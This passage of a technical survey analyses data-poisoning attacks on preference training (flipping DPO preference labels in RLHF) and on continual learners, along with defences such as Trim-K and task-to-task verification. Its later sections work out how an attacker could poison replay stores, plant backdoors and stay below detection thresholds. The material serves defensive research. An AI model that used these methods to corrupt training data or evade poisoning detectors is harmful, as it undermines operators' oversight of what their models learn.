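Earlier in 2026, the same researchers had shown how an attacker could choose flips in a fixed preference dataset. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang and colleagues studied a log-linear model, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features and gives higher-scoring answers a higher probability. Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. An honest preference contributes −β(1 − σ)v to the DPO gradient, where σ is the model's current probability for that preference after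 adjusting for the reference model. The reversed preference contributes βσv. The difference is always

β v

whatever the model has learned so far.

This turns the attack into a problem of choosing which comparisons to flip. The attacker picks target parameters and calculates the gradient of the honest loss there, g†. Training on the altered data will end at the target if the flips change that gradient by exactly −g†, so the attacker looks for the smallest set of comparisons whose shifts add up to −g†. If the match is only approximate, leaving a gradient of length e, and the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least m in every direction, the trained parameters end up within e/m of the target.

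Finding such a set is computationally hard in general, and for some targets none exists. Yang and colleagues proposed two methods. One uses techniques for finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points) and recovers the smallest set under certain conditions. The other is greedy and repeatedly adds the comparison that best matches the part of the gradient still to be cancelled. In tests on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the greedy method worked much better when the comparisons' shifts pointed in clearly different directions.

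They also proved a minimum. No feature vector is longer than 1, so one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. An exact attack therefore needs at least

‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips. If β is 0.1 and g† has a length of 10, the attacker needs at least 50. The true number can be much larger because the shifts rarely all point in the required direction.

The formula suggests that more honest data would protect the model only if it covers subjects on which the target changes the model's answers. The gradient g† is a sum over all comparisons. If the target changes the answers on every subject, the length of g† grows in proportion to the dataset, and so does the minimum number of flips. If the target differs from the honest model only on one narrow subject, comparisons on unrelated subjects add nothing to g†, so collecting more of them does not raise the minimum. This agrees with the near-constant counts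 in the language-model experiments, although those models are not log-linear.

### Removing the most influential comparisons

Trim-K, a later defence by Yang and colleagues, uses the same property. The size of the shift, β‖v‖, is the same whether or not an attacker has reversed the preference, so the defender can calculate it from the altered data. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the largest possible shifts and trains on the rest, without trying to identify which preferences are false. K must be at least the number of flips the attacker can make.

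With N comparisons in total, the method guarantees that the gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on honest data by at most

B + K δ / (N − K)

where δ is the largest shift among the comparisons that remain. The second term covers the flips that survive trimming. B is the cost of trimming itself, meaning the change in the gradient that removing K comparisons would cause even if every label were honest. Dividing the total by μ, the minimum curvature of the loss on the remaining data, limits how far the parameters can move from those trained on honest data. This holds at every step of training, provided the parameters stay within a fixed distance R of their starting point.

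Suppose, for illustration, that N = 1,000 and K = 50, and that the 50 most influential comparisons have shifts of 1.5 while the others have shifts of 0.2. Without a defence, an attacker can change the average gradient by up to 0.075. After trimming, surviving flips can change it by only 0.011. But under the paper's general formula, B may be as large as 0.085, which would make the total guarantee worse than for ordinary DPO. That formula always gives a total at least as large as the undefended worst case. Trimming therefore has a provable advantage only if the removed comparisons would have taught the model roughly the same things as the rest, so that the actual B is small. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not rank the methods.

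A second version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps every comparison but gives the most influential ones less weight. Either version can also include regularisation towards the starting parameters. A penalty of strength λ changes the limit on the parameters to

(Δ + λR) / (μ + λ)

where Δ is the bound on the gradient without the penalty. This is a weighted average of Δ/μ and R, so the penalty improves the guarantee only when Δ/μ is larger than R.

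The main experiment used 160,000 training comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and reversed 48,000 of them, or 30%. Yang and colleagues call this a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far each model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on honest data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

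| Attack | Method | Difference from the honest model |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the most influential comparisons | Ordinary DPO | 0.155 |
| | Soft-Trim-K | 0.064 |
| | Trim-K | 0.018 |
| Greedy attack towards a target | DPO with regularisation | 0.1296 |
| | Soft-Trim-K with regularisation | 0.1232 |
| | Trim-K with regularisation | 0.1176 |

The attack on the most influential comparisons is the easiest case for Trim-K, because Trim-K removes those same comparisons and is given their number. Against the greedy attack, which is closer to a real attacker's aim, trimming reduced the difference by only 9.3% beyond what regularisation achieved.

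Across three preference datasets, both trimming methods with regularisation did better than ordinary DPO when an attacker reversed 20% to 30% of the preferences. With smaller attacks, the loss of honest information and the effect of the penalty could outweigh the benefit. As with several of the robust bandit algorithms, the operator has to choose the limit K in advance. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method discards useful feedback.

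Trimming by influence may also miss a narrow attack. The score measures how different two answers are. It ignores whether the preference is surprising and whether many similar ones arrived together. An attacker who knows the rule could reverse preferences between answers that differ only in the targeted detail, such as a false claim about one company. Each reversal would then have less effect, but trimming would remove fewer of them.

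## 2026: Which attack schedules a continual learner can withstand

The certificate of Bose and colleagues assumes that the attacker always has the same chance of supplying the next example. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) lets the attacker choose which rounds of training to poison. The learner receives T datasets, called tasks, one after another and cannot revisit earlier ones. A task could be one week's feedback.

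After each task, the learner chooses the parameters w(t) that minimise

average loss on task t + ½ ‖w − w(t−1)‖²_H

The second term regularises the model towards its previous parameters. The matrix H sets how strongly this term penalises movement in each direction, and the operator can change H for every task. An infinitely large H leaves the parameters unchanged, which amounts to rejecting the task.

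### Frequency, size and shift

Hu and Duan describe an attack by three properties:

- Frequency is the number of poisoned tasks, K. An attack is frequent if K grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays below a fixed number however long the stream becomes.
- Size is the budget M, a limit on the expected sum of squared changes to one task's data. An attack is bounded if M grows more slowly than T, and unbounded otherwise.
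- An attack is shifted if the changes have a non-zero average, given everything the attacker knows. Raising every rating by one star is a shifted attack, whereas random errors that cancel on average are not.

Their results depend on the combination:

| Frequency | Size | Shifted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee that the error shrinks to zero |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee |
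| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Error shrinks to zero if the learner checks each task |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Error shrinks to zero |

False votes are always shifted attacks under this definition. If the honest label is +1, an attacker limited to +1 and −1 can only lower it, so the changes cannot average to zero. The favourable result in the last row therefore doesn't apply to thumbs-ups or spam reports.

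### Why regularisation cannot remove a steady lie

The proof uses a learner with one parameter. Honest labels equal the true value w* plus noise, and the attacker adds the same amount Δ to the label in every task. The learner's new estimate is c(t) times the old one plus 1 − c(t) times the latest label, where c(t) is larger when regularisation is stronger. The average error after T tasks is

Δ + c(1) c(2) … c(T) · (w(0) − w* − Δ)

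If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the estimate ends up Δ away from the truth. Otherwise, part of the starting error remains permanently, even with no attacker. Any regularisation that lets the learner reach the truth from unaltered data therefore also lets it reach the false value from manipulated data. Labels from a true value of 5, shifted by 1, are identical to unaltered labels from a true value of 6.

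An attacker with an unbounded budget can use independent noise instead of a steady shift, because averaging over T tasks divides the variance of the noise by at most T. If the attacker adds noise with variance 100 to each of 100 tasks, or variance 10,000 to each of 10,000 tasks, the average still has a variance of at least 1. A cap on accepted values prevents this attack, but not a small steady shift.

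The theorem covers only learners that use the regularised update above, and in its proof the attacker poisons every task. When every task is poisoned, no method could recognise the shift from the labels alone. Other methods can do better when the attacker poisons only a minority of tasks. For example, suppose one task in ten has a shift 100 times the standard deviation of the noise. Over many tasks, the average is then off by 10 standard deviations, but the median is off by only about 0.14 standard deviations if the noise is normally distributed.

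The damage can also be small when there is no guarantee. For example, an ordinary user who adds a few false ratings to every round carries out a frequent, bounded, shifted attack. But for the linear learner discussed under rate limits, the harm is at most the attacker's share of the feedback times the largest accepted value.

### Telling an attack from a real change

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) separates virtual drift, a change in the inputs, from real drift, a change in how labels depend on inputs. An operator can detect virtual drift without labels but usually needs labels to detect real drift, which is a problem when an attacker supplies some of them. If many users suddenly mark a shop's newsletter as spam, the shop may have started sending worse mail, or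 a rival may have organised the reports.

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) already treated poisoning as a kind of drift and proposed a drift detector designed to be less sensitive to poisoned examples. But a drift alarm is weak evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran a standard drift detector, EDDM, on models that detect attacks in networks of connected devices, and only a small share of the alarms coincided with poisoning.

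To tell an attack from a real change, an operator needs information the attacker cannot influence. For example, trusted annotators could label a small sample from each round. If their labels change in the same way as the users' labels, the change is probably real.

### Comparing two consecutive updates

Hu and Duan propose task-to-task verification as a defence against infrequent attacks. A simpler check that flags any task causing an unusually large update could also flag honest tasks, because an honest task that follows an attack may cause a large update by correcting the damage.

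Their method combines the last two updates so that the effect of everything before them cancels. In the one-parameter learner with constant c, let u(t) be the update w(t) − w(t−1) and y(t) the label in task t. Then

u(t) − c · u(t−1) = (1 − c) · ( y(t) − y(t−1) )

Dividing by 1 − c gives the difference between the two labels, whatever state the model was in before.

Suppose c = 0.9, the true value is 0, and an earlier attack has left the estimate at 5. An honest label of 0 moves the estimate to 4.5, an update of −0.5. A second honest label moves it by −0.45. Both updates are large, but the verification score is 0. If the second label is a false 3 instead, the update is only −0.15. Judged by update size, this task would look less suspicious than an honest one, but its verification score is 3.

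With many parameters, the calculation uses only directions on which both tasks contain data. The full procedure is:

1. The learner trains on task t and keeps its two previous models, w(t−1) and w(t−2).
2. It calculates the score from the last two updates.
3. It compares the score with a threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores.
4. If the score is too high, the learner returns to w(t−2) and discards both tasks, because the score doesn't reveal which one was poisoned.
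5. Otherwise it keeps the new model and waits for the next task.

An isolated attack therefore usually makes the learner discard one honest task as well as the poisoned one. An attacker who poisoned every second task could make it discard almost everything, so Hu and Duan do not recommend this defence against frequent attacks.

### The error bound and its assumptions

With a threshold taken from theory, the expected squared error of the final parameters is at most of order

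K² / (εT)

ε is the allowed probability of any false alarm on honest tasks over the whole stream. To keep false alarms this rare without assuming a particular noise distribution, the threshold must grow in proportion to √(T/ε). Each undetected attack can shift a task's labels by about that much. The final model is roughly an average over T tasks, so K such attacks move it by about K√(T/ε)/T. Squaring this gives the bound.

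The bound is useful only in long streams. With 10 attacks in 100 tasks and ε = 0.05, it is 20 times the variance of the label noise, ignoring constant factors. With 10 attacks in 100,000 tasks, it falls to 0.02 times that variance.

The proof requires the labels to be a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise of known variance. It also assumes that the attacker can change only the labels. The data must cover every direction in a fixed proportion of the tasks, since otherwise the error would not vanish even without an attack. Most importantly, the true parameters must be the same in every task. The guarantee therefore does not cover real changes in how labels depend on inputs, which are the hardest to distinguish from poisoning.

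Hu and Duan argue that the linear case is informative because many continual learning systems train only a final linear layer on top of a pretrained network. That argument does not cover continual fine-tuning that changes all the weights of a language model.

### Protecting the directions that false labels move most

Against frequent, bounded attacks without a shift, Hu and Duan keep every task and choose the regularisation to limit the damage. The attacker does best by concentrating the noise where the model is most sensitive. Suppose a learner estimates a feature's weight from one example. A label error of 1 changes the estimate by 0.1 if the feature's value is 10, but by 10 if the value is 0.1.

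The learner therefore takes smaller steps in sensitive directions. Let γ(j) measure how much information a task contains about direction j. In the example, γ(j) is the squared feature value. Within the group of directions that need protection, the defence makes each step proportional to √γ(j). The same amount of false noise then does equal damage in all of them, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. The learner rebalances the steps after every task, assuming that each task may be poisoned.

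With the standard regularisation that Hu and Duan use for comparison, the part of the error due to the attack is about M/(Tγ) for the weakest direction. With their defence, it is roughly

M / ( T · (Σ f(j) √γ(j))² )

leaving out ordinary noise. Here f(j) is direction j's share of the remaining error in the protected group. If two directions have γ = 1 and γ = 0.01 and equal shares, the attack contributes 3.3M/T instead of 100M/T.

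These shares do not stay equal, however. The learner takes steps ten times as large in the stronger direction, so the error there shrinks faster and the weaker direction accounts for a growing share of what remains. If every task carries the same information, Hu and Duan's equations imply that the new bound eventually approaches the old one, so the defence gives a temporary advantage rather than a permanently faster rate. Their synthetic test fits this reading, since it showed lower average error over only ten tasks.

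### Tests with 100 tasks

Hu and Duan split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, into 100 tasks of 500 images each, and did the same with CIFAR-10. They trained only a linear layer on features from a pretrained network for CIFAR-100, and a small network from scratch for CIFAR-10. In each case, the attacker poisoned 10 randomly chosen tasks.

Task-to-task verification detected all ten attacks in both tests. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the defence stayed close to that of a model trained without an attack. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and iCaRL, two methods without verification, learned more slowly. EWC is a standard form of regularisation that protects parameters important to earlier tasks, while iCaRL stores a few examples of each class and trains on them again with each new task. The attacks on CIFAR-100 were barely visible in the accuracy but appeared as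 clear peaks in the verification score. The CIFAR-10 model was less stable under attack, which Hu and Duan attribute to its lack of pretraining.

The CIFAR-100 attack was easier to detect than a careful attack on labels would be. The attacker added 10 to all 768 features of each image and left the labels unchanged, so comparing average features between tasks would probably also have revealed it. Because all the tasks were random parts of one dataset, the test contained no real changes that could cause false alarms.

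An earlier scheme shows how much false alarms matter. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* describes a defence that also saves a copy of the model before each task and restores that copy if the task looks poisoned. To detect poisoning, it measures how much training on the task has changed the network's internal responses at each layer, and compares this with the change during one early task that the operator assumes is clean.

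In a test where 8% of tasks were poisoned, the scheme detected 80% of attacks that corrupted every class and 60% of those that corrupted half the classes. It classified 92.3% of all tasks correctly under the first kind of attack and 86.2% under the second, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%. Based on these figures, about half of the alarms were false under the first kind of attack and more than two-thirds under the second. Each false alarm makes the learner discard a clean task.

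According to the same study, validation accuracy is a poor warning sign. Operators often set aside part of the new data for validation, so if the new task is poisoned, the validation set is too, and the model may do well on it while failing on clean data. Stronger regularisation did not remove the harm. In the study's experiments, a tenfold increase in regularisation strength reduced the relative loss of accuracy on later tasks from 12.6% to 7.4%, but raised the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1% to 7.1%.

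### Stored examples as a defence and a target

Replay means training on stored examples from earlier tasks together with new data. In Hu and Duan's tests of rare attacks, iCaRL, which uses replay, did better than EWC because its stored examples were clean and helped correct the model. It kept only 5 examples per class for CIFAR-100 and 10 for CIFAR-10.

The result reversed when the attacker added carefully chosen noise to every CIFAR-100 task, with iCaRL doing much worse than the regularisation-based methods. Hu and Duan attribute this to iCaRL's lack of a penalty on large updates, which leaves the most sensitive directions exposed. Examples stored during a constant attack may also be poisoned.

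Replay also failed to prevent an attack that appeared in August 2026. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) trained models on ten classes, one at a time. The attacker labelled all the examples of one class as a class the model had not yet learned, such as handwritten 2s as 9s. When the real 9s arrived, the model learned them less well.

This label swap lowered accuracy on the later class in all 36 combinations tested on MNIST, by up to 62%. On CIFAR-10 the largest drop was 40%, and all three continual learning methods tested, including iCaRL, were vulnerable. An operator who investigated the task in which accuracy fell would find only untampered data, because the false labels had arrived earlier. Restoring the model from just before that task would not undo their effect.

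The distance between the poisoned task and the targeted task made a clear difference when the attacker kept the labels and replaced the images with those of a later class, but not when the attacker exchanged labels. The largest drop on MNIST, 60%, occurred when the attacker poisoned the first task and targeted the last. Both attacks altered an entire task, which an ordinary user could rarely do, and Kluss and Bunzel leave the poisoning of smaller shares of a task to future work.

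Attackers can also target the stored examples. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, August 2026) tested a model that classifies network traffic as harmless or as one of seven kinds of attack. The model stored 1% of the training examples from each class for replay. When the attacker changed the label of every stored example, accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053. Storing 5% or 10% made almost no difference, since the attacker again changed all the labels. The poisoned model did about as badly as one without replay, which scored 0.0052.

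A backdoor in the same store was much harder to notice. The attacker altered the timing features of some stored examples and labelled them harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 0.97, but in six of nine measurements, 95% to 100% of malicious traffic with the same timing pattern passed as harmless. The other three measurements gave impossible rates above 100%, which Ariffin and colleagues attribute to how they estimated success.

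This attacker could write directly to the store. Someone who submits false feedback has less control, but the operator may save that feedback and replay it. In the one-parameter spam filter, the effect of a single false report soon fades. But if the operator replays the report once every 20 updates in place of an honest one, it shifts the estimate by 0.05 on average for as long as it stays in the store. After detecting an attack, the operator therefore has to both restore the model and remove the suspicious examples from the store.

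### What an attacker can do below the threshold

The tests of verification used large shifts and did not include an attacker who tried to avoid detection. The following calculations are original illustrations of what such an attacker could achieve against a one-parameter learner that averages one label per task. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.05. The attacker poisons ten tasks, separated by honest ones, and shifts each label in the same direction by just less than the threshold:

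| Tasks | Typical error without an attack | Added error, threshold valid for any noise | Added error, threshold for normally distributed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.0065 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.00008 |

With the general threshold, the error the attacker adds shrinks as the stream grows but stays at about 63 times the typical honest error. If the operator knows that extreme noise is rare, they can use a lower threshold, such as the one Hu and Duan derive, and the attacker gains far less.

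An attacker who poisons neighbouring tasks can apply a larger total shift, because the score measures only the difference between neighbours. Ten separate attacks just below the threshold add up to nearly ten times the threshold. If the attacker instead increases the shift by just under the threshold in each of the last ten tasks, the total is nearly 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times the threshold. This suits a deadline objective, since the stream ends before an unpoisoned task can produce a difference above the threshold.

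The proof also has a gap when neighbouring tasks are shifted equally, because its bound on the harm from each undetected attack holds only if the next task is honest. Suppose the attacker adds 1,000 to the labels in the first two of 100 tasks. The two labels agree, so the learner accepts both. The honest third task triggers an alarm, and the learner returns to its model from two steps earlier, which includes the first false label. The final estimate is off by about 10, a squared error of about 100, whereas the bound for two attacks is about 0.8. The guarantee therefore needs a further condition, such as honest tasks between the poisoned ones. A cap on accepted labels would also prevent a shift this large.

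Another weakness of the threshold used in the experiments is that it rises with recent scores. An attacker who keeps each new score at 2.4 times the average of the previous five triggers no alarm, and after ten tasks the score can be 40 times its normal level.

Ratings have a fixed range, which limits the harm an attacker can do, but the attacker can still start slowly. Suppose each round has 10,000 ratings of +1 or −1, and honest opinion is evenly divided. With a threshold set for 100 rounds and normally distributed noise, an attacker who suddenly supplied 20% of the ratings, all −1, would almost certainly trigger an alarm. An attacker who increased their share by one percentage point each round would reach 20% after 20 rounds, with about a 5% chance of triggering an alarm.

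An operator could detect this gradual attack by comparing the current round with one from several months earlier. But users' opinions can also change in that time, so the operator would again have to decide whether a large difference reflected a real change.
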